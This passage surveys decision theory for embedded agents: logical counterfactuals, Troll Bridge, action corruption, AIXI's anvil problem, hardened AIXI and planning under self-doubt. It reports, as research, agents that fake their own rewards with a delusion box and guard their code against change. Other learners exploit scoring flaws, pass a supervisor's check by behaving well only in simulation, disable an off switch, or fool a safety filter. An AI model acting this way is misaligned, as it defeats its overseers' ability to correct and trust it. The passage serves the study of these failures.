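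The size of the payoffs makes no difference. The agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point, because it has become certain that crossing would cause the explosion. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for years, then discover the proof and never cross again.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader defended the agent's reasoning, arguing that an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is good must have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should not reason that only a madman would make it, and that a madman would play the rest of the game badly. The move may look mad only because the player always avoids it. This seems right as a rule for judging options, and it counts against the agent's certainty about the explosion.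 Demski accepted that the rule would not get the agent across the bridge, and that Troll Bridge may be too hard. Even so, chicken rules block one kind of circular proof and make another possible.

### Conditioning on an action the agent will not take

EDT compares actions by means of conditional probabilities instead of proofs. The probability of a result *B* given an action *A* is

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}$$

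If the agent is certain that it will not take *A*, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why it is not enough for the agent to be slightly uncertain, as it would be if it allowed for hardware failure. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof on the assumption that it does. Second, even if a small chance of acting differently gives the formula a value, that value may not be sensible.

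Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, and that damaged circuits reduce the agent's utility by 100 through later mistakes. A cosmic ray sends it right on one trip in a million, and it goes right undamaged on one trip in a billion. If it goes right, the probability that it is damaged is about 99.9%. The expected utility of going right is 10 − 0.999 × 100, or about −90, so the agent goes left, even though it would get more by going right undamaged.

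The agent would prefer the right path only if that probability were below 5%, which means more than 19 right turns by healthy agents for every one by a damaged agent. But healthy agents will rarely turn right until the right path looks better to them.

The agent's beliefs are accurate, and an engineer who saw it turn right should indeed check its circuits. Soares and Fallenstein, who discuss a similar case, trace the error to how the agent uses these beliefs. Its probabilities include information about what could cause it to turn right, but to choose well it needs to know what turning right would cause. The mere possibility of a hardware fault is therefore enough to distort the agent's comparison of its options.

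CDT avoids this mistake by setting the action to "right" in its model, leaving the circuits unchanged, and calculating that the right path is worth about 10. This requires a model in which the action is a single variable that can be changed on its own. Soares and Fallenstein object that a real action arises from many transistors, and that some ways of computing it might overheat the machine. CDT also changes one twin's action while holding the other's fixed, although two copies of a deterministic program with the same input cannot act differently. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to change the algorithm's output so that every copy changes together, but that is again a logical counterfactual.

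Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. Suppose it goes right at random on one trip in a thousand. Nearly all of its right turns are then healthy ones, so the probability of damage given a right turn falls to about 0.1% and the right path is worth 9.9. The agent must be unable to predict when it is about to experiment, or it could treat those trips as a special case and learn nothing from them about its other trips.

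Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken consistently. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer could not foresee it or might excuse it as an oddity. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is worthwhile, but the interviewer would not hire an agent that was disposed to steal. The self-driving car had the same problem, since its careful driving worked well only while it was unexpected. Exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either, if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random.

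### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Vladimir Slepnev, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), wrote Newcomb's problem as a short computer program. The program runs the agent's code to get its choice, puts the million in the opaque box unless that choice is "both boxes", and then runs the code again to calculate the payment. The program takes no input, so replacing each reference to the agent with the agent's code gives a single program that always returns the same number. Nesov calls such programs constant, and asks in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) how an agent could control one.

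Nesov's answer depends on the difference between inferring that a statement is true and making it true. Before deciding, the agent usually can't infer its decision or what the world program returns, which depends on that decision. But by deciding, it makes statements about its decision true or false. Before that, it can prove a conditional statement: if it takes one box, the world program returns $1,000,000, and if it takes both, $1,000. Nesov calls this a "moral argument" for taking one box, meaning a statement whose proof leads the agent to act. By taking one box, the agent makes the first condition true and so determines that the constant world program returns $1,000,000.

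In a second version, Omega predicts with its own program, which gives the same output as the agent's but looks completely different. An agent that searches the world program for its own code will find only the place where it picks up the boxes, so it will treat the prediction as given and take both. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out for itself everything that depends on its decision, which Nesov calls ambient control. The problem description should therefore not mark where the agent acts.

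One of the agent's two suppositions is impossible, but the agent never discovers this, and Slepnev explains why. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for one action, it could prove that the action was impossible, and from that it could prove that the action led to any payoff. It would then take the action to get an enormous payoff, even though it had proved that it would not. This can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. Each option therefore appears to have one definite result, which gives a deterministic program a workable idea of what it "could" do.

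But Slepnev's argument guarantees only that the agent is right about the action it takes. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is right in this sense, because it correctly expects $5 from taking the five. A comment on Slepnev's essay shows that agents that use probabilities have the same weakness. Suppose a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a faulty source of beliefs makes the agent 99% sure that action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both beliefs turn out to be true when read as "if" sentences in formal logic. The first is true only because the agent did not take action 1, so a record of true beliefs is no evidence that an agent understands its options.

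The method also fails when one agent judges another. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Someone searching for proofs about this program can prove that if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3, because it never returns Medium, and may therefore recommend Medium as its best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complicated a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. Nesov's account explains how a decision can determine a fact that was already fixed, but it needs something like the chicken rule to value the other options correctly.

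### A different action or a different program

Jessica Taylor, who works on the theory of agents, has proposed two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. In Taylor's example, a robot reads its source code, finds that it is program A, and takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X. But it remembers thinking it could have taken action Y, and wants to make sense of that thought.

The first proposal is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only facts about what the robot does and observes. While the robot is choosing, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each possible action. Slepnev's agent works this way. Once the robot knows that A returns X, asking what would have happened under Y is no longer meaningful.

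A drawback is that the robot's options then depend on who is considering them. Suppose an observer with a faster computer already knows that the robot will take X. For this observer, every sentence beginning "if the robot takes Y" is trivially true, so the observer has trouble judging whether the robot chose well. The robot can also still find spurious proofs if it becomes sure of its action too early. Demski would replace the "if" sentences with conditional probabilities and treat these as basic instead of defining them by division, so that even an action with probability zero could have a value. Demski thinks such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. It would still need a source for those values, since neither division nor experience could supply them.

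Taylor's second proposal is policy-dependent source code. Program A does not return Y, so a robot that took Y would have had some other program, B, and would have read B when it inspected itself. The mistake was to change the action while holding fixed what the robot had read. Avoiding that mistake removes the need to imagine an impossible world. However, what the robot reads in the morning now depends on what it would do in the afternoon, whereas models of agents normally let observations depend only on earlier actions.

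Kocurek makes a similar argument about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that evaluates actions by what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. If "the agent's algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent turns out to have, a different output is possible, and FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A different output becomes impossible again only if the agent is certain that it would have the same algorithm whatever it did. Taylor's robot rejects that assumption, even though it has read its code.

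Of Taylor's two proposals, Taylor finds that nonrealism leads most naturally to an agent that takes account of what it has learned so far, while policy-dependent source code leads most naturally to an updateless agent, because the agent then makes suppositions about its whole policy.

Demski raised several objections to policy-dependent source code. If the robot had program B, its programmers must have written B, so something about them must also have been different, and tracing these differences back leads to different initial conditions or different laws of physics. Taylor accepts this and expects that the differences can be traced back to such facts without contradiction. But a world that differs so much may be a poor guide to action. Suppose a robot has learned over a lifetime that going left yields a reward of 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having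 a program that would go right even after that experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be one where the robot's past was a fluke and going right usually yields 100, in which case the robot would go right and receive 5.

Demski also sketched how this could happen repeatedly. Suppose some programs go left, except that after *N* turns they go right if they have gone right no more than one time in *N*. Suppose also that a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are extremely generous. By about the tenth turn, the robot can imagine a lucky counterpart that goes right, and it copies that counterpart to avoid being an unlucky robot. It may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits to guessing freely about how such a robot would reason. Taylor's defence is that if we know a program chooses the better path and then suppose that it chose the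 worse one, it is easier to believe we were wrong about the program than that a perfect chooser chose badly. This is reasonable as a judgement about what to believe, but the robot has to decide where to go, and its true program is not in doubt.

One commenter suggested keeping the change as small as possible, so that the imagined program is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Judea Pearl's method for ordinary counterfactuals makes a similar local change. Taylor agreed that this was one form of policy-dependent source code. It prevents the robot from imagining wildly generous worlds, but it leaves open who wrote the altered program. It is also unclear where to make the change. If only one of the two garden robots that share a water tank has its copy changed, its twin behaves as before, and taking more than a fair share looks best, as it does under CDT. If the change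 is in the original file from which both robots received their program, the twin changes too, and the fair share looks best. Taylor also noted that a troll could treat a special exception in the code as a bad reason for crossing. In a later comment, Taylor judged that policy-dependent source code works less well than it had first seemed.

### Control over the output

Deliberation still matters despite these difficulties. The garden robot's code fixes its action by making it compare waiting with watering, and in this sense the robot controls what it does. We can check this without supposing anything impossible by giving the same program new payoffs that make watering the better choice under a grey sky. A robot that weighs its options will then water, whereas the program that always returns "Low" will still return "Low". This kind of control doesn't guarantee good choices, as the five-and-ten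 problem shows.

The robot controls the output of its program, but this does not give it control over which program it has. Demski's robot on the right-hand path confuses the two when it acts as though going right could give it the history of a luckier machine.

An agent's control over its output extends to wherever else the same computation runs, such as in a twin or an exact simulation inside Omega. For programs that are merely similar, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that control should fall off sharply as the similarity decreases, but they don't know how this would work. Finding the copies is also hard, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in another programming language, or allow for an opponent that copies it only 80% of the time. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that agents with slightly different algorithms can fail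 to cooperate if each asks only what its own output would bring about, and would cooperate reliably if each asked what its output indicates about the other's. But an agent's output can also indicate that a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, so an agent that reasons this way must be able to tell which indications should count.

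## When the environment changes an agent's actions or code

An agent controls its output only while its hardware works. If a cosmic ray flips a bit at the wrong moment, a robot goes right even though its program selected "left". This is an example of action corruption, in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent selected.

### What counts as action corruption

At each step the agent selects an action *a*, and the world carries out *f*(*a*, history), which may be a different action. If chance plays a part, *f* gives probabilities instead. Write *h* for the history so far and *a*′ for the action carried out. An agent with policy π then behaves as though it had the policy

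$$(f\circ\pi)(a'\mid h)=\sum_{a}f(a'\mid a,h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Suppose the garden robot's valve sticks open a quarter of the time when the robot selects "wait". Under a grey sky, waiting is worth 8 and watering 4.8, so selecting "wait" is now worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4.8 = 7.2, which is still better than selecting "water". If someone has crossed the wires so that each command triggers the other action, a robot that knows this should select "water" to wait.

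These faults are easy to handle because they work like noise in the environment. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard treatment. If the replacement action depends only on the selected one, we can average over the possible replacements and treat the result as part of the environment's rules, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. But this works only if the agent's records include the action it selected. It also fails if the interference depends on the agent's whole policy, for example when a supervisor tests how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

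Corrupted rewards are a different problem, in which the robot does wait but a faulty sensor reports the wrong score. Much recent work on corruption in reinforcement learning is about this kind of bad information. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) deals with false rewards and states. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) deals with stored training data in which some states, actions or rewards are wrong. When a recorded action is wrong, the error is in the record, and nothing interfered with the action itself.

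A change to the agent's code can last much longer than a stuck valve. If a flipped bit alters the utilities stored in the robot's program, every later choice may be different. Since *f* can depend on the history, it can describe the resulting behaviour, but only if we imagine the original program still making selections that have no effect. That program may no longer exist after the code changes.

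### The anvil and the overheating box

The anvil problem is the best-known example of an agent failing to understand its own hardware. The entry *Anvil Problem* on an AI research wiki credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its computations. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* considers what AIXI might expect instead. If it has spent its life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If its camera lens is often dirty, it might even expect a better view once the camera is out of the way.

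The obvious repair of adding programs that stop to AIXI's list of possible environments has a weakness. AIXI favours short programs, and an instruction to stop makes a program longer without improving its account of what AIXI has seen so far. The standard mathematics already allows for an ending, however. Wyeth and Hutter explain that AIXI's probabilities may add up to less than one, and that the missing part represents the chance that the interaction ends. If an ending counts as zero reward for ever, AIXI has a reason to avoid it, but it still has to work out that an anvil would cause one.

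Defenders of AIXI reply that any learner can be ignorant of a danger it has never encountered, and that a permanently black screen with the lowest possible reward is a valid hypothesis for AIXI. This is a fair reply to the claim that AIXI can't represent anything like death. But people also learn about death by watching others die, and *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI has no reason to apply such lessons to itself, since it doesn't regard itself as one mind among many.

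*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent can harm itself just by thinking. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one prize, worth 1, or try to crack the box open and take all ten, worth 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, and the box contains a thermometer. If the calculation makes the agent give off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets 0, whatever it does.

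Soares argues that Hutter's framework can't describe this game. If two agents both crack the box, one running on cool hardware should receive 10 and one running on hot hardware should receive 0. An environment program whose only input is the agents' actions has to give both the same result. Describing the game therefore requires an agent theory.

When Soares announced the report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015) in an online post, a reader asked why the agent couldn't have sensors that measure its own heat, so that it could observe the relevant facts. Wyeth also considers the example a poor one, because a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations it runs will learn how they affect its surroundings, including the thermometer. If it has no control over them, the game is unfair to it, though with enough experience it could still predict the heat.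 These replies seem right about practical machines, but they don't refute Soares's formal point, because the heat still comes from the calculation and not from the action.

Wyeth suggests changing the game so that the heat damages the agent's own hardware and makes it take actions it didn't intend. AIXI would then fail to learn the danger no matter how much experience it had. Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case that shows why.

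### The robot in the radioactive room

A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in its circuits and make it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning one of these rooms is worth 10, smashing the equipment inside costs 20, and staying out is worth 0. On four visits in five, the radiation makes the robot smash the equipment, whatever it had selected. The true value of entering is

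$$0.2\times 10+0.8\times(-20)=-14$$

so the robot should stay out. If AIXI controls the robot, and its history contains the actions the robot actually performed, it will reason as follows:

1. The robot enters, and AIXI selects "clean". Radiation flips a bit and the robot smashes a pump. The history now contains the action "smash" and a reward of −20.
2. AIXI updates its beliefs. It multiplies the weight of each candidate program by the probability that program gave to the percepts, given the actions. Each program receives "smash" as an input, so no program gains weight for predicting it.
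3. After several visits, AIXI has learned that smashing costs 20 and cleaning earns 10. Both beliefs are correct.
4. AIXI considers entering again. Its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, so it values entering at the larger of 10 and −20, which is 10.
5. Staying out is worth 0, so AIXI enters.

After a thousand visits the robot has lost about 14,000 points, and AIXI still values the next visit at 10. More experience only increases its confidence that smashing is a bad idea. It doesn't estimate how likely it is to smash something because, as Wyeth puts it, AIXI "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them", and each time it plans to behave properly.

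If the history in step 1 instead contained "clean", the action AIXI selected, AIXI would learn that it loses 20 on four out of five visits when it chooses to clean this room. It would value entering at −14 and stay away. Defenders of AIXI had relied on this version when they argued that interference with its actions was harmless. They said that if choosing one action has the effect of another, AIXI simply faces a different environment, one that is on its list.

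AIXI's usual definition doesn't settle which action belongs in the history. It specifies what AIXI should do after histories that AIXI itself could produce, and without interference those never contain an action AIXI would not have selected. Histories that do are called off-policy. Hutter had long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself, and Wyeth disagreed. They eventually found they had been assuming different rules for off-policy histories.

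### Hardened AIXI

Under the rule that sends the robot back into the room, AIXI treats its past mistakes as if a friend had made them while playing a game and then handed it the controller. AIXI learns nothing about the game from those moves except their results. Wyeth and Hutter propose that AIXI instead ignore its record of past actions and work out what it would have selected at each step. Wyeth calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

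The calculation starts from the first step, where there is no history, and finds the action AIXI would select. It then adds the first percept and finds the second selection, and continues in this way up to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\cdots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Hardened AIXI takes the percepts *e* from memory but recalculates all the actions *a*\*. When it looks back at the radioactive room, it finds that it selected "clean" each time and usually lost 20 points. It learns to expect a loss from selecting "clean" there, and it stops going in.

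A theorem makes this precise. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ*f* be an environment that includes the corruption *f* in its own rules, so that it accepts the selected actions and then alters them itself. If *V* is the expected total reward, then

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hardened}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

Hardened AIXI with corrupted actions therefore does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI in a world with unreliable controls. The proof works because hardened AIXI selects actions based only on its percepts, so we can treat *f* as part of the environment instead of the agent without changing the probability of any percept sequence. If *f* and μ are computable, μ*f* is one of the environments on AIXI's list, so AIXI can learn about it in the usual way.

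While its hardware works, hardened AIXI will in effect believe that its selections control the robot, because that hypothesis predicts the robot's movements better than a hypothesis about its chip. The chip determines those movements even then, so a hypothesis about it could explain them all. But the chip's behaviour is very hard to predict from physics, whereas hardened AIXI knows its own selections exactly. During interference, the hypothesis that its selections control the robot fails, and AIXI learns to recognise those conditions.

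The recalculation itself must be free of errors, which is a large assumption for a robot whose circuits are being hit by radiation. The stored percepts must also survive. Recalculating every past selection multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far. A practical version could only approximate AIXI's selections, so after an upgrade it might disagree with choices it had made on slower hardware and classify them as corrupted. It might then seek more computing power to reduce this supposed corruption, although nobody has proved that it would.

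### Teaching AIXI about its hardware

Hardened AIXI can learn only from interference that it survives, so it needs some preparation before it encounters an anvil that could crush its chip. Wyeth proposes that engineers teach it about the world while tampering with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. They might disturb one circuit at a time and let it observe how its movements change. The simplest explanation of these disturbances would involve the physics of the chip. From this, AIXI could infer that crushing the chip would permanently corrupt its actions and might prevent it from ever receiving reward again. It still couldn't believe that the chip produces its selections, but it would have a strong reason to protect the chip.

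*The Problem with AIXI* had already examined a similar plan for ordinary AIXI. In the dialogue, a defender of AIXI suggests attaching a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down, and giving it small punishments as it approaches anything dangerous. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to predict what its programmers consider dangerous. If it met a hazard they were unlikely to notice, it would expect no punishment and so have no reason for caution. It might also observe that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test the edge of a cliff once everyone has left. Small punishments also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

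Safe tampering avoids some of these difficulties, because a jammed arm makes the robot worse at its task whether or not anyone is watching. It doesn't help with hazards that give no warning and resemble nothing in the training. AIXI also learns nothing from tampering if it loses its memory of the event. The defender proposes punishing AIXI a little whenever it gets close to such an accident, but this again requires the programmers to know what the dangers are.

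Hutter argues that people coped with the world for centuries while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies. Critics reply that pain protected them, and that people who can't feel pain injure themselves badly. Engineers could similarly protect a robot by lowering its reward whenever its sensors detect damage, and AIXI would learn to avoid damage long before it understood what the signals meant. The anvil problem then looks more like a reason to supervise AIXI at first than a proof that it must destroy itself. But this protection comes mostly from the engineers' knowledge of the hardware rather than from AIXI's theory of the world.

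### Agents whose code the environment can rewrite

In two 2011 papers, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had instead built the threat into the agent's beliefs. In one, the environment could read the agent's code but not alter it, and the agent could modify itself. The agent was mortal in the sense that it could change its code so badly that it could no longer pursue its utility. The other paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also let the environment write the agent's code.

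The set-up resembles the first stage of their 2012 model. After each action, the environment returns an observation *o* and the program *c* that the agent will run next. The value of action *a* after history *h* is

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\big]$$

Here ρ is the agent's prior, *u* is the utility of the new history *h*′, and *w* is the weight given to that moment. *c*(*h*′) is the action that the returned program would select next. AIXI's formula instead has a maximum over the agent's next actions. If entering a room would lead the environment to return a program that smashes pumps, Ring and Orseau's agent takes the smashed pumps into account when it calculates the value of entering.

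They also gave their agents a "delusion box", a device that can alter an observation just before it reaches the agent. It represents any shortcut by which a real agent might interfere with its own inputs. The paper first considers agents whose code is safe and then exposes the code to the environment:

| Agent | What it values | With its code safe | When the environment can change its code |
|---|---|---|---|
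| Reinforcement-learning | Reward signals | Sets its own reward to the maximum | Behaves like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Fakes those observations | Finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Feeds itself predictable inputs | Protects its code, but the box blinds it to threats |
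| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use the box consistently | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |
| Survival | Keeping its original code | Not considered | Avoids danger, and may stop exploring |

The reinforcement-learning agent need not be certain that the box exists to use it. Let *p* be its probability that the box is real, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box, with rewards running from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than *p*, and not using it is worth less than 1 − *p*(1 − *r*). The agent will therefore use the box if *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and possibly at lower values. This threshold is two thirds when *r* is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent can use the box at a much lower probability. If it could reach its goal in ten steps without the box, or see the right observations after three steps with it, a probability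 above 1/128 is enough.

Once this agent gets the highest reward at every step, its score can fall only if it loses the program that operates the box. Ring and Orseau show this for the special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its reward to 0. The agent then receives full reward exactly when its original code is intact. A survival agent scores under the same condition, so the same behaviour is best for both.

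The reinforcement-learning agent can use the delusion box to fake its reward and still see the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations. This creates a dilemma when their code is at risk, because they need real information to avoid threats but can't gather it while using the box. The goal-seeking agent might make itself safe first, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

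Caution also has drawbacks. In one example, an environment deletes the survival agent's program for a single step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers the deletion sufficiently likely, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for general AI, since it alone behaved as its designers intended. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and several apply only to agents that already know their environment. The formula lets an agent account for a threat to its code only if the prior ρ gives that threat a reasonable probability or the agent survives long enough to learn about it.

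### Learners whose actions someone modifies

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt tested what ordinary learning programs do when something changes their actions. They added a function to the Markov decision process, *P*(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that the world carries out action *a* in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, including what the learner would do in other states. It can represent a damaged motor, a safety rule that blocks certain actions, or a supervisor who inspects the program before letting it proceed.

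They compared four algorithms. Three of them estimate the value of each action by adding the reward it brings to the estimated value of the next action, and they differ in which next action they use:

- **Q-learning** uses the next action with the highest estimate.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy, as if nothing would interfere with it.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the world actually carries out next.
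- **Evolution strategies** don't estimate the value of single actions. They try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most.

In the radioactive room, Q-learning would make AIXI's mistake for the same reason. It would learn that cleaning gives a reward of 10 and smashing gives −20, and then value entering the room at 10, the better of the two. Virtual Sarsa would also value entering at 10, because its policy is to clean. Empirical Sarsa would use what actually happens in the room and value entering at −14, and evolution strategies would discard policies that lead the agent into the room.

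Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if nobody modified the actions, as long as they keep trying every action in every state. Interference can prevent them from doing so by blocking some actions altogether. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but in some problems they have none. Other researchers had noticed that Sarsa adapts to modifications and Q-learning doesn't, and had guessed that this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following. The proofs showed that this explanation was wrong, because Virtual Sarsa also learns about its current policy but ignores modifications.

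In the main experiment, a learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. In simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the learner loses 3.

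Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average scores in this table follow from the payoffs:

| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
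| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest learner that preferred reality would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa keep trying to exploit the real task even though the supervisor stops them every time. Empirical Sarsa learns that real tasks go badly and avoids them. When it faces one, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because it accounts for interference with its later actions but not with its current one. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well in the simulation and therefore gets past the supervisor.

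A designer may not want the highest score. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here because they openly try to exploit the flaw, which lets the supervisor see that the scoring is wrong. In an earlier project, by contrast, a learner found inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Two further tests showed that ignoring interference can be safe or harmful. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables its off switch. In the other, the learner passes a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later movements random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The designers wanted the learner to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky,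 but none of the four did both, because each algorithm either allows for changes to its later actions in both tests or ignores them in both.

A designer can get both results from Q-learning by choosing what to record. If the whisky test records the movements that the learner selected, drunkenness becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid it. If the off-switch test records the actions carried out, Q-learning will continue to ignore the supervisor. Hardened AIXI uses the same remedy but reconstructs its selections instead of storing them. The remedy doesn't cover the supervisor with the simulation, because that supervisor's decision depends on what the learner would do in a state it isn't in.

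In all these experiments the learning program stayed intact. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, instead let the environment change an agent's sensors, motors and learning algorithm, as a virus might do to a software agent that moves between computers. Standard learning methods failed to settle on a policy in several small test problems. Miles's own algorithm, which also evaluates changes the agent chooses to make to itself, solved some of them under ideal conditions.

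## Planning without full trust in one's future actions

Most plans depend on the agent's later actions. If something may alter an agent before it finishes a plan, as radiation altered the cleaning robot's movements, the agent has to decide how much it can trust itself to carry out the plan. Self-trust is an agent's confidence that its later selves will act as it now plans. Some planning methods assume complete self-trust, while others treat the agent's later actions as one more thing to predict.

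### Two ways to plan

Sequential planning assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. If *h* is the history so far, the value of action *a* is

$$Q_{\text{seq}}(h,a)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\Big[r+\max_{a'}Q_{\text{seq}}(hae,a')\Big]$$

One-step planning replaces the best next action with an average over the actions the agent expects to take:

$$Q_{\text{one}}(h,a)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\Big[r+\sum_{a'}\rho(a'\mid hae)\,Q_{\text{one}}(hae,a')\Big]$$

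Here ρ(*e* | *ha*) is the agent's probability for the percept *e*, which includes the reward *r*, and ρ(*a*′ | *hae*) is its probability that it will take action *a*′ next. In both methods, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

A one-step planner looks as far ahead as a sequential one and adds up all the rewards it expects, but it optimises only its current action and predicts its later ones. AIXI plans sequentially. Among the learning algorithms that Langlois and Everitt tested, Q-learning and Empirical Sarsa differ in a similar way. Q-learning's estimates use the best next action, while Empirical Sarsa's use the action that actually follows.

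### Sink or Swim

Wyeth describes a case, suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor, in which the two methods disagree. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The obvious plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that staying is worth 0, crossing 10 and drowning −100. A sequential planner works out that swimming is the best action once it is in the water, so it values jumping at 10 and jumps. A one-step planner needs a probability *p* that it will swim. It values jumping at

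$$10p-100(1-p)=110p-100$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. If the agent gives itself a 95% chance of swimming, jumping is worth 4.5 and it jumps. If it gives itself an 80% chance, jumping is worth −12 and it stays.

The agent's doubt may be mistaken, since a one-step planner in the water would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim. But on the shore, the agent relies on a prediction about its behaviour in the water, where it has never been. It never collects the evidence that would correct this prediction while it stays ashore, so it may never leave. Wyeth points out that any Bayesian agent can fail to explore if it believes that the world may contain inescapable traps. The failure is more jarring here because the only trap is the agent's own behaviour, and a designer could remove the doubt by making the agent plan sequentially.

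That remedy has a cost if the doubt is justified. Suppose a fault makes the agent sink on one crossing in five, whatever it selects:

| | The agent would always swim | A fault makes it sink one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential planner | Jumps and gets 10 | Jumps and gets −12 on average |
| One-step planner that gives itself an 80% chance of swimming | Stays and gets 0 | Stays and gets 0 |

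If it could survive sinking, a sequential planner that records the actions it carried out might never learn from the experience because, like AIXI in the radioactive room, it would plan to do better next time. An agent that trusts itself completely overlooks faults in its later actions, but one that trusts itself too little may never carry out a good plan. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

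### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have debated a similar choice for decades. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. The best result would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting the editor find somebody else.

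Suppose a man is asked to write a review. If he accepted, he would not write it, though only his own later choices would prevent him. Actualists hold that he should decline, because we should judge an option by what would actually happen if he took it. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism. They agree that the professor ought to accept and write the review, treated as one long action, but they deny that he ought to accept. Many philosophers find it strange that someone could have a duty to do two things together but no duty to do the first. Possibilists also object that actualism lets people escape their obligations through their own faults, since the worse the professor's habits are, the less we can ask of him. The actualist can reply that if the professor accepts, the book will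 go without a review, however much we blame him.

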